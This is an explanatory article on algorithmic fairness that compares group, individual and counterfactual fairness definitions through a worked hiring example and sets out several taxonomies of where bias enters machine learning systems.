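# Fairness definitions in AI and the sources of bias they address

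## What a fairness definition measures and what "bias" means

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions about people treat them fairly, how to measure unfairness, and what to do about it. Lenders use such predictions to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen applicants, and judges to decide whom to hold before trial. The questions predate the software, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, date them to the 1960s, when psychometricians, who design and study mental tests, began to examine how fairly educational tests predict performance at school or work.

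The current wave of research grew quickly from 2016, when the US news outlet ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who were not re-arrested, black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true, because ProPublica and Northpointe had measured different things.

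Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness definitions. Under most of them, a system is fair if some quantity, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, is equal across groups. A smaller group of definitions compares individuals with one another, or a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A separate literature lists the ways bias gets into a system. Anyone choosing a definition needs to know both the available definitions and the sources of bias, and to have some idea of how they connect.

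### From features to a decision

A prediction system uses features, the facts recorded about a person at the time of the decision, such as income or years of experience. The protected attribute, written G for group, is the trait that defines the groups being compared, such as sex or ethnicity. Discrimination law specifies the protected attributes in fields like credit and housing. In other fields the analyst chooses them, and an analyst who checks sex and ethnicity separately can miss discrimination that affects, for example, only black women.

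A formula then turns the features into a score, S. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor who treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is making a decision by applying a threshold to the score. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so even a score computed from two numbers can produce errors that are more common in one group. Machine learning differs mainly in that the computer fits the formula to past cases, usually so that S estimates the probability of some outcome.

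The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose wrongly accepting a person causes a loss of c and wrongly rejecting one causes a loss of d. For a person with score s, accepting has the lower expected loss when (1 − s) × c is less than s × d, or equivalently when s is above c / (c + d). The threshold is 0.5 if the two losses are equal, and 0.8 if a bad loan loses the bank four times as much as a missed good one. The decision, D, is 1 for people at or above the threshold and 0 for everyone else.

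A model is meant to predict the true outcome, Y, such as whether a person is qualified, is ill, or would repay a loan. The data contain only a recorded label, L, which some person or process produced and which can be wrong. In the usual example, developers of pretrial tools want to predict crime but use re-arrest as the label, so a group that the police arrest more readily for the same conduct will look more criminal in the data, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome, though in practice analysts compute it from L.

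Set the decision against the outcome and each person lands in one of four cells. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix.

| | Positive outcome (Y = 1) | Negative outcome (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive decision (D = 1) | True positive | False positive |
| Negative decision (D = 0) | False negative | True negative |

Dividing down a column gives error rates for people who share an outcome. The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of qualified people who get the positive decision, and the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of unqualified people who get it. Dividing along a row gives the share of people with a given decision who turn out to have the outcome. For people who get the positive decision, this share is the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1).

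The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as mistaken positive predictions over all positive predictions, but that is the false discovery rate. The two rates can differ greatly, as the next table shows.

### The running example

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a classifier to screen 2,000 job applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The employer's records list 500 applicants in A and 300 in B as qualified. In both groups, the classifier selects 80% of the applicants recorded as qualified and 20% of those recorded as unqualified.

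| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| Total selected | 500 | 380 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
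| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 80% | 63% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 80% | 80% |

An applicant from B can object that people in A are selected at 50% and people in B at 38%, so the system fails demographic parity. The employer can reply that a qualified applicant has the same 80% chance in either group, and an unqualified one the same 20%, so it meets equalized odds. A manager who works with the new recruits will notice that 37% of those from B are unqualified against 20% of those from A, which is a failure of predictive parity. (That 37% is the false discovery rate in B, where the false positive rate is 20%.)

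The 12-point gap in selection comes entirely from the difference in base rates. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times one minus its base rate. Both of these rates are the same for the two groups, so the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.12. It therefore matters where the 500 and the 300 came from, and the same table could result from several causes. Whoever assessed the applicants may have underrated people in B, or the people from B who applied may be unlike those who did not. The records could also be right, with B's schools worse after decades of underfunding.

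Fairness definitions based on counting people in the cells of a confusion matrix also leave out much that matters to fairness. Mitchell and colleagues note that these definitions treat every error of one kind as equally bad, although refusing someone a loan for education may do more harm than refusing an equal sum for a holiday home. The definitions also take as given the pool of applicants, however it was formed, and the choice of actions. For example, a pretrial tool can produce equal detention rates across groups even when text message reminders of court dates might have made detention unnecessary.

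### Which errors matter

In the hiring example, people want the positive decision, so the people wronged are the qualified applicants whom the employer turned away, 100 in A and 60 in B. The same table could describe a bank's fraud screen, with "qualified" meaning fraudulent and "selected" meaning that the bank freezes the account. People want to avoid that decision, so the people wronged are the honest customers with frozen accounts, 100 in A and 140 in B. The group with more wronged members changes from A to B, even though the numbers in the table stay the same.

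Lending models often code default, the bad outcome, as the "positive" class, which swaps false positives and false negatives. *Classification* describes this as a frequent source of confusion. It therefore helps to state in words who each error harms before comparing any rates.

*Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing models, suggests, as a rule of thumb, looking at false positives when an intervention is punitive and at false negatives when it is assistive, since unneeded help does little harm and missed help may do a lot. *Case Study* (2020) applies this reasoning to a programme that prepared social-service recommendations for people likely to face another misdemeanour charge. Flagging someone by mistake wasted some staff effort, but missing someone meant they went without help. The staff could prepare recommendations for only a small fraction of the people who would be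 charged again, so any model would have produced many false negatives.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a system that also directs help, in this case to students at risk of failing, but its "positive" prediction is that a student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the advisers never see. The rule of thumb works only if it is first restated to match what "positive" means in the system. It also assumes that each decision clearly either helps or punishes, but some are mixed. For example, a loan to someone who cannot repay it may hurt the borrower's credit record as well as the bank.

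### Three senses of "bias"

People use the word "bias" for a statistical error, a social injustice, or a measured gap between groups. The reference definition in *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) combines these meanings, covering "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes. This reflects how people talk, but it is little help to someone who has to fix a system, because an inaccurate record and an unjust school system need different repairs.

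The statistical sense of bias concerns the distance between an estimate and the true value, and probably goes back to Ronald Fisher, according to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025). Mitchell and colleagues adapt it to training data, where it means a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. They concede that the term strictly applies to estimators, not data. If the employer's assessors marked down qualified people in B, the 300 is biased in this sense.

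Data can be free of statistical bias and still reflect injustice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect measurement of crime would reflect how a society defines crime and anything objectionable in the society's structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from lending. The average black American has less wealth and income than the average white American, so a bank with flawless financial records will score black applicants lower on average. If past discrimination produced the difference, the bank's scores may compound it, and better data collection would not remove this bias because the records are already accurate.

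The third sense, the one in most headlines, is a difference in some rate between groups. Only this sense can be shown directly by a table like the employer's, but a gap in the table is less conclusive than it looks, because some gaps are due to chance. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that standard audits often flag violations in small subgroups when the differences are essentially due to chance. Chance will almost never produce a 12-point difference in selection rates with 1,000 applicants in each group, but it quite often will with 50 in each, where the same rates mean 25 people selected against 19.

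Other gaps are real but harmless, or even wanted. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that intentionally gives groups unequal amounts of resources by allocating them according to patients' risk.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, propose a formula that might cover all three senses, that bias is systematic deviation from some norm. A model can then be statistically biased but morally acceptable, or the reverse. Waters and Honenberger consider a similar formula, deviation from a standard, too loose because it would count any crime as a bias for departing from the law. They prefer to describe bias in terms of broken symmetries. The looser formula seems good enough for choosing a fairness definition, because it requires anyone who says "biased" to name the norm. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, shows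 why this matters, arguing that most definitions in use implicitly take the decision-maker's profit as the norm and that the literature conflates statistical bias with misclassification.

### Two lists and a missing link

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 types of bias and 10 definitions of fairness. The biases range from historical bias, illustrated by a 2018 image search that returned few female chief executives when women ran only 5% of Fortune 500 companies, to funding bias, where researchers skew their results to please a sponsor. Several types overlap, with representation, population, sampling and self-selection bias all concerning who ends up in the data.

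Mehrabi and colleagues arranged the biases around a loop in which data train an algorithm, the algorithm's output affects what users do, and users' behaviour becomes new data. They sorted the main fairness definitions by whether they apply to groups or to individuals. In their introduction, they said they would discuss how bias and fairness "are coupled", but they said little about this. At the end of the chapter on definitions, they reported that measurement error can work in favour of some fairness criteria and advised readers, in one sentence, to pay attention to the sources of bias. A later chart matches types of definition with research areas such as language processing and clustering, rather than with biases.

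Mehrabi and colleagues come closest to linking biases to fairness definitions in a passage on income. In a widely used US census dataset, men earn more than women on average, and they relay the argument that this is because women work fewer hours. On that view, equalizing average incomes while ignoring hours would be reverse discrimination. The example is open to dispute, since why women worked fewer paid hours is also a question of justice. Still, it uses the cause of a gap to choose a suitable comparison, which readers could not do for the rest of the 23 biases and 10 definitions.

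*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) had already pointed out that choosing the right measure of a dataset's bias requires knowing what bias the dataset contains. To get around this, it studied what happens when someone misjudges the bias and then chooses a metric. Both works leave open which definition addresses which source of bias, and under what assumptions. For the employer, answering this means finding out why the records show 500 qualified people in one group and 300 in the other.

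## Sorting the definitions by what they compare

Most fairness definitions are variations on a few comparisons. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) sorted 20 of them by the information each uses. The simplest use only each person's group and the decision made about that person. A larger set adds the recorded outcome, and some of these replace the yes-or-no decision with the score it is based on. The rest either compare similar individuals or rely on a causal model, which specifies which facts about a person influence which others.

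Verma and Rubin then applied the definitions to a single classifier they trained on the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants and records whether each had a good or a bad credit score. They compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women, because the data contain no single women. Of the 13 definitions that use group statistics, the classifier met five, failed six and partly met two. Some of these verdicts are matters of judgment, since Verma and Rubin set no tolerance in advance and counted a definition as met despite a three-point gap in accuracy, which they considered minor. The classifier predicted a good score for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. Among applicants whose recorded score was good, it did so for 86% of both sexes. Among those whose recorded score was bad, it did so for 70% of men and 55% of women, so most of the men's advantage came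 from this group.

The names are a poor guide to what a definition compares, so it is safer to go by the formulas. Mitchell and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". In Verma and Rubin's list, demographic parity is also called statistical parity, group fairness and equal acceptance rate, and equalized odds is also called disparate mistreatment.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) uses a more compact scheme for the group definitions, taken from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. It has three variables: the group G, the decision D and the outcome Y. Two variables are statistically independent (written ⊥) if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Most group definitions amount to one of three statements of independence, or a weaker version of one.

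| Condition | In symbols | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | D ⊥ G | A person's group is no help in predicting the decision |
| Separation | D ⊥ G, given Y | Among people with the same outcome, group is no help in predicting the decision |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ G, given D | Among people with the same decision, group is no help in predicting the outcome |

Separation and sufficiency both involve Y, and in practice an analyst has to use the recorded label L in place of Y. Independence is the only one of the three definitions that uses neither.

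### Comparing selection rates

Demographic parity is independence applied to a yes-or-no decision:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

In words, the groups have equal selection rates. In the hiring example, the rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76. This falls short of the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues point out in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (2022) that people often cite this rule as a legal definition of fairness, although the guidelines describe it as a rule of thumb and allow lower ratios where the job justifies them.

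Even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity here. If the employer selected exactly the applicants recorded as qualified, it would take 50% of A and 30% of B. Castelnovo and colleagues call the definition "non-conservative" because meeting it generally means changing the status quo. Separation and sufficiency are conservative because a classifier that reproduces the records exactly always satisfies them.

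Equal rates are also compatible with careless selection. To reach 50% in B, the employer needs 120 more people. Suppose it picks them at random from the 620 it had rejected, of whom 60 are qualified. About 12 of the 120 will be qualified, and only half of everyone selected from B will be, compared with 80% from A. Carey and Wu write that independence "enables laziness" in this way. Castelnovo and colleagues add that if people hired this way perform poorly, that may reinforce the prejudice the employer wanted to break.

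Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some respect R that the analyst regards as a legitimate reason for different treatment:

P(D = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(D = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every value r

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 applicants in A have experience in the trade and only 400 of the 1,000 in B do. If the employer selects 62% of experienced and 22% of inexperienced applicants in each group, the totals are the same 500 and 380 as before. The employer now meets conditional demographic parity, and the whole 12-point gap comes from the groups' difference in experience.

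Whether this is a good defence depends on R. If an employer counts only unbroken years of full-time work, the measure will favour men in many places. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) warns that conditioning on a proxy, a feature that partly stands in for the protected attribute, can mask a disparity. Castelnovo and colleagues describe how a credit rating could become such a proxy. If one group starts with lower ratings, its members pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default, and the defaults then appear to justify the ratings.

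### Comparing error rates

Equal opportunity compares only the people who have the positive outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants (Y = 1) have the same chance of selection in either group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for unqualified applicants (Y = 0), and for a yes-or-no decision it is equivalent to separation. The employer's classifier meets both requirements because it selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in each group. But the employer computed those rates from its own records. If its assessors wrongly marked some qualified people in group B as unqualified, rejecting those people counts as correct.

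Equal opportunity alone doesn't restrict how the employer treats unqualified applicants. The employer could select every unqualified applicant from A and none from B and still comply. Equalized odds rules this out, but tossing a coin for each applicant also satisfies it, because this would select half the qualified and half the unqualified in each group. An employer can also equalize rates by selecting fewer qualified people from one group. If a classifier found 90% of the qualified people in A and 80% in B, randomly rejecting one in nine of the applicants it selected from A would lower A's rate to 80% without helping anyone in B.

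Some people prefer to compare overall accuracy, which is 80% for both groups in the hiring example. Grazioso and colleagues show that a lender can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. In their example, one of two men and one of two women can repay a loan. A lender that approves both men and refuses both women is right half the time for each sex, but its two errors favour a man and harm a woman.

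Accuracy is also hard to classify. Carey and Wu list it under independence, although computing it requires the outcome, while Grazioso and colleagues keep it apart from all three conditions. Carey and Wu also place treatment equality under separation, but it doesn't belong there because it compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which depends on base rates as well as error rates. For the employer, separation holds exactly, yet the ratio is 1 in A (100 to 100) and 0.43 in B (60 to 140).

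### Comparing people with the same decision or score

Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks at the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The same share of the applicants the employer selects should be qualified in each group, but the share is 80% in A and 63% in B. Full sufficiency also requires the same share of rejected applicants to be unqualified in each group. This share, called the negative predictive value, is 80% in A (400 of 500) and 90% in B (560 of 620). Selection is therefore stronger evidence of being qualified in A than in B, and rejection is weaker evidence of being unqualified.

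Castelnovo and colleagues describe predictive parity as taking the decision-maker's point of view and equalized odds as taking that of the people being assessed. A bank can compute predictive parity from its own accounts, because it needs to know only which of the people it lent to repaid. To compute the true positive rate, which equalized odds requires, it would also have to know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

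Predictive parity can hold even when an employer rejects most of the qualified applicants in one group. Suppose the employer selected only 80 people from B, 64 of them qualified. Then 80% of those selected from each group would be qualified, but the employer would be turning away 236 of the 300 qualified applicants in B.

Calibration extends the comparison from the decision to every value of the score:

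P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Calibration requires that people with the same score have the positive outcome equally often, whatever their group. A stricter version also requires that this share equal the score, so that seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Verma and Rubin's credit classifier was close to calibrated at high scores but not at low ones. At a score of 0.1, all of the men and 30% of the women had good credit on record, though the 100% figure suggests that few men had that score.

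A score can be calibrated without distinguishing between people in the same group. The employer could give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.3, which are the groups' base rates. Both scores would be correct as probabilities, and any threshold between them would select all of A and none of B.

### Comparing individuals

The simplest rule for individuals is fairness through unawareness, under which the protected attribute is not an input to the decision:

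D = f(X), where the features X do not include G

If a model doesn't use group membership as an input, two people with the same features get the same decision whatever their group. Checking this requires only a list of the model's inputs. However, other inputs can carry much of the same information as group membership. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, give postcodes and spending patterns as stand-ins for race in credit scoring, and colleges and extracurricular activities as stand-ins for gender in hiring. They argue for keeping all potentially relevant variables, at least in a first round of training, partly because removing them makes unfairness harder to detect.

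A test by Verma and Rubin seems to show the opposite, but it could not have detected proxies for sex. They copied each applicant's record, changed the sex, and compared the two predictions. When sex was an input, the predictions differed for 8.8% of applicants. When they retrained the classifier without it, the predictions never differed, and they concluded that no other feature was acting as a proxy for sex. The predictions could not have differed, because a classifier without sex as an input must give the same answer for two records that differ only in sex, however many proxies it uses.

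Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues formalized in 2012, is broader. Similar people should get similar treatment, and the formula makes this precise with two measures of distance:

distance(outcome of i, outcome of j) ≤ K × distance(i, j)

Here i and j are any two people and K is a constant. If K is 1 and two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of selection may differ by at most ten percentage points. The formula has to apply to chances or scores, because a hard threshold will usually separate two nearly identical people.

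Whether a classifier meets this definition depends on how similarity between people is measured. In one test, Verma and Rubin set the distance between applicants to their age difference divided by 56 years, the largest in the data. They then made copies of each applicant that differed only in age. None of the copies five years apart violated the definition, and 6.7% of those 25 years apart did. But people 25 years apart are at a distance of 0.45 on this measure, so the definition allows their predicted chances to differ by 45 percentage points because of age alone. Anyone who regards age as a protected attribute would call that discrimination.

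More neutral measures don't solve the problem. Castelnovo and colleagues note that with ordinary geometric distance between features, any smooth formula satisfies the definition. A good measure has to capture what matters for the task and leave out what doesn't, and they consider designing one almost as hard as defining fairness. Rejecting everyone also easily satisfies the definition.

### Comparing a person with a hypothetical self

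Counterfactual fairness compares the decision a person received with the one they would have received as a member of another group. For someone in B it requires:

P(D would be 1 if G were A | G = B, X = x) = P(D is 1 | G = B, X = x)

Calculating the left side requires a structural causal model. Carey and Wu define this model as a set of internal variables, whose values are determined within the model; external variables, whose values are determined outside it; an equation for each internal variable; and a probability distribution over the external variables.

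Suppose the employer uses a test, and that schools in A coach their pupils for it, which adds five points. The model is then X = U + 5 for people in A and X = U for people in B, where X is the test result and U is everything else that affects it. An applicant from B scores 70, and the pass mark is 72. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what is known about the person to infer U, which is 70.
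2. Change the group from B to A and leave U as it is.
3. Recompute the result, which becomes 75.

The applicant failed but would have passed as a member of A, so the test is not counterfactually fair. Changing the group on the form while keeping the score of 70 would not have revealed this, which is why fairness through unawareness is a much weaker definition. Subtracting five points from the score of everyone in A would make the test counterfactually fair. Verma and Rubin's stricter definition, which requires that the decision not depend on anything the group influences, would rule out using even the corrected scores.

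The model is the weak point because nobody can observe the same applicant growing up in the other group. Castelnovo and colleagues note that infinitely many counterfactual models fit any given causal structure, and that data generally can't be used to choose between them. An employer that preferred to attribute the five points to talent could write a model in which the test is fair.

It is also unclear what changing someone's sex or race would involve. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men and women at different rates, and women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into, so a man's female counterpart would probably have applied to a different department. If the comparison includes that change, fairness requires that the choice of department not affect admission. If the comparison holds the department fixed, the choice is treated as the applicant's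 own. Castelnovo and colleagues call this second version path-specific counterfactual fairness, because the analyst decides which routes from sex to the decision are acceptable. The problem is harder for race. A change of race could mean a different entry on a form, a different name and neighbourhood, or a different family history going back generations, and each gives a different counterfactual.

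### What each definition needs, and how they relate

The definitions differ a good deal in the data needed to check them.

| Definition | Data needed | Relies on the recorded label? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Group, decision | No |
| Conditional demographic parity | Group, decision, the chosen factor | No, unless the factor is the label |
| Equal opportunity | Group, decision, and who has the positive outcome, including among the rejected | Yes |
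| Equalized odds | Group, decision, outcome for everyone | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Group, and outcome for the people selected | Yes |
| Calibration | Group, score, outcome at every score | Yes |
| Fairness through unawareness | The model's inputs | No |
| Individual fairness | Features, scores, a measure of similarity | No, unless the measure uses the label |
| Counterfactual fairness | Group, features, the prediction formula, a causal model | No |

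The last column concerns only the check. A classifier trained on wrong labels can pass a check that never uses them.

Castelnovo and colleagues arrange the definitions along two dimensions. The first runs from group fairness to individual fairness. The second separates observational definitions, which an analyst can compute from records of what happened, from causal definitions, which also need assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Fairness through unawareness is causal, because testing it directly means creating records in which only the group has changed.

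They also argue that group and individual definitions fall on a single scale, ordered by how much group-related information a decision may use. Under demographic parity, no feature may produce a difference in selection rates. Under unawareness, a decision may use anything except the protected attribute. Conditional demographic parity lies in between and moves towards unawareness as the analyst conditions on more features. Conditioning on the outcome gives equalized odds. On this view, people who disagree about group and individual fairness mostly disagree about which features are legitimate grounds for a decision. This seems right, and it explains why choosing R, a distance measure or acceptable causal routes raises the same question in each case.

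An experiment on US census records gives some support. Castelnovo and colleagues predicted whether people earned over $50,000, then measured the ratio of women's to men's selection rates and the share of predictions that stayed the same when they switched the recorded sex. Unawareness gave a ratio of 0.33 and left every prediction unchanged. Conditional demographic parity gave a ratio of 0.38 with 89% of predictions unchanged, and demographic parity gave 0.84 with 78% unchanged. The conditional version barely raised the ratio, probably because they conditioned on marital status, which is closely related to sex in these records. A cruder method, dropping the six of 14 attributes most correlated with sex, gave a ratio of 0.74 and left every prediction unchanged. Greater parity between groups therefore does not always require treating otherwise identical people differently, although dropping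 features discards information that may be useful for prediction.

### Gaps inside groups

Every group definition compares averages, which can hide large differences within a group. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 women and 500 men, and the employer raises B's selection rate and lowers A's until both are 44%.

| | Women selected | Men selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 340 of 500 (68%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |
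| Group B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 340 of 500 (68%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |
| Both groups | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 880 of 2,000 (44%) |

The employer can show demographic parity between A and B, and between women and men, while women in B have less than a third of the chance that women in A have. Kearns and colleagues, whose work Grazioso and colleagues summarize, named this "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to fix a result.

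One remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as a separate group, but five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average just under two per combination. Kearns and colleagues proposed subgroup fairness, which requires approximate parity across a large family of subgroups and weights each gap by the subgroup's size. The weighting keeps chance differences in tiny subgroups from dominating the result. But it also counts a 30-point gap affecting 1% of applicants as only 0.3 points, so a small minority can still do very badly.

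### More than two outcomes

Most of these formulas assume a yes-or-no decision, but many decisions have several possible results. An employer might interview some applicants, put others on a waiting list and reject the rest. If it interviews 30% of each group but puts 30% of group A and only 10% of group B on the waiting list, a formula that counts only interviews as a "yes" shows no gap.

Grazioso and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of merging. They sorted census records into three classes: low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. They trained a classifier to predict the class and compared its predictions for men and women. When they tested each class against the other two combined, the gaps in selection rates were 5, 32 and 27 percentage points. An auditor who tested only the low-income, low-education class would find the 5-point gap and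 miss the 32-point one.

For demographic parity, an auditor can avoid this by testing every class and reporting the worst result, which here gives the same 32 points as Grazioso and colleagues' three-class measure. The problem is harder to fix for error rates, because merging classes also hides the direction of a mistake. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject, and misclassifies 20% of the true subprime applicants in each group. If it upgrades the misclassified applicants in A to prime and rejects those in B, a test of subprime against the rest shows 80% correct in both groups. Grazioso and colleagues therefore propose comparing each kind of error separately, for every pair of true and predicted classes.

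The largest discrepancies come from records of students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, grouped by gender and by whether they were international students. For predictive parity, a classifier trained to separate dropouts from everyone else showed a gap of 0.23, while the three-class measure gave 0.63. Part of the 0.40 difference comes from the definitions, because the two-class version checks only students predicted to drop out, while the three-class version takes the largest gap across all three predictions.

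Merging classes can also exaggerate a gap. When the other two classes were merged and compared with "still enrolled", the gap in accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.40. The three-class figure may itself be too high, because it is the largest of many differences, some of them between small groups, and so tends to reflect chance gaps of the kind Ferrara found in audits of small subgroups.

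## Finding where the bias enters

The same fault in a model can need different fixes, depending on its cause. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher's model for detecting heart attacks misses more cases in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker trains a model on CVs and human ratings of them, and finds that it seldom recommends women. He also collects more data on women, but its recommendations don't change. More data helped the researcher because she had too few examples of women. It didn't help her co-worker because his ratings were prejudiced, and the new ones came from the same source.

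### Three lists of sources

In 1996, before most AI systems learned from data, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an early classification of bias in computer systems. They called a system biased only if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly, and they sorted bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who design the system. For example, an employer's programmers might write a rule that marks applicants down for career breaks. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as when a recruiter's screen shows only the first ten applicants in alphabetical order. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, such as when an employer gives a test written for local school-leavers to people who trained abroad.

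Suresh and Guttag sort sources of bias by the stage of a machine learning project at which they arise. An earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, listed six sources, and they later added learning bias.

| Source | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model | Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
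| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some group for the model to work well on it | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used dataset, came from the US. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognizing bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor stand-in for the trait of interest, or a poorer one for some groups | If a company monitors one factory more closely than the others, its workers seem to make more mistakes |
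| Aggregation bias | Developers fit one model to groups for which the same feature means different things | General language tools misread posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where some phrases that looked aggressive were a local rapper's lyrics |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens differences in performance | A training method that protects privacy reduces the influence of rare examples, so the model gets worse at groups with little data |
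| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success hides poor performance | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face datasets, so a product could fail on them and still score well |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its purpose | Courts have used tools that predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences |

The first three sources concern how people generate the data, and the other four concern how they build and use the model. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) used this division to look for bias in software that identifies people by their voices. A project can have several sources of bias at once, and a bias can reinforce itself. In the factory example, the extra recorded mistakes may lead the company to monitor the same site even more closely.

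*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses three broader categories: systemic, statistical and human bias. Statistical bias is systematic error, as when a survey of job seekers reaches only people with smartphones. Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* summarizes the other two. Systemic bias arises when institutions operate in ways that disadvantage some groups, for example through racial discrimination. Human bias can arise when people fill in missing information, for example by judging a person by the neighbourhood they live in. Schwartz and colleagues argue that current remedies concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook systemic and human bias.

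### Where the lists overlap and disagree

The lists often put the same fact under different headings. Suppose the employer's assessors underrated people in B. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this pre-existing bias, because the prejudice existed before the system. Suresh and Guttag put the cognitive biases of people who label data under measurement bias. In the NIST scheme it is human bias, or systemic bias if the employer's rules produced the low ratings.

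How we classify a bias can affect how we correct it, and arrest records are an example. Suresh and Guttag treat the effect of heavier policing on these records as a measurement problem. Dignum and Bensch, in *Bias in Machine Learning*, use a very similar case, in which areas with more police report more arrests, as an example of sampling bias. Either description can be right, depending on what each row of the data represents. If each row is a person, an offender the police never caught is mislabeled, and an analyst has to change labels to correct the data. If each row is a crime, unreported crimes are missing, and the analyst has to add or reweight rows.

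The names also vary. Dignum and Bensch found researchers using "sampling bias", "selection bias" and "population bias" for the same thing. They use "learning bias" for the preference for some formulas over others that every machine learning program needs to generalize from examples, whereas Suresh and Guttag use it for a source of harm. Representation bias and selection bias are also easy to confuse. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a perfectly random sample of that age group has no selection bias, but a model trained on it may still do badly for pregnant people because it has so few examples of them to learn from.

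The lists also disagree on whether bias has to be unfair. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition requires unfairness, but NIST's statistical category does not. Waters and Honenberger avoid the question by sorting biases according to what a system departs from. Error biases are departures from the facts, inequality biases are departures from equal treatment, and process biases are departures from an ideal way of reasoning. These categories work well for describing a biased system, but they give little information about how the bias got there.

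Suresh and Guttag's list is probably the most useful for someone choosing a fairness definition, because each source of bias corresponds to a step that somebody could change. They write the process as a chain of functions, in which one function draws a sample from the population, others turn people's traits into features and labels, and another turns features into predictions. Collecting more data changes only the sampling function, so it can help with representation bias but not with measurement bias, since the new records go through the same faulty measurement. It usually won't help with historical bias either, although a developer can deliberately over-sample some people so that the training data no longer reflect the past. Making predictions independent of group probably won't fix aggregation bias, which arises because a model ignores real differences between groups.

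NIST's broader categories include problems that can arise before anyone collects data. But the employer's figures of 500 and 300 have more specific possible explanations: wrong labels, an unrepresentative set of applicants, or accurate records of unequal schooling. Choosing between these requires some idea of what is true beyond what the data record.

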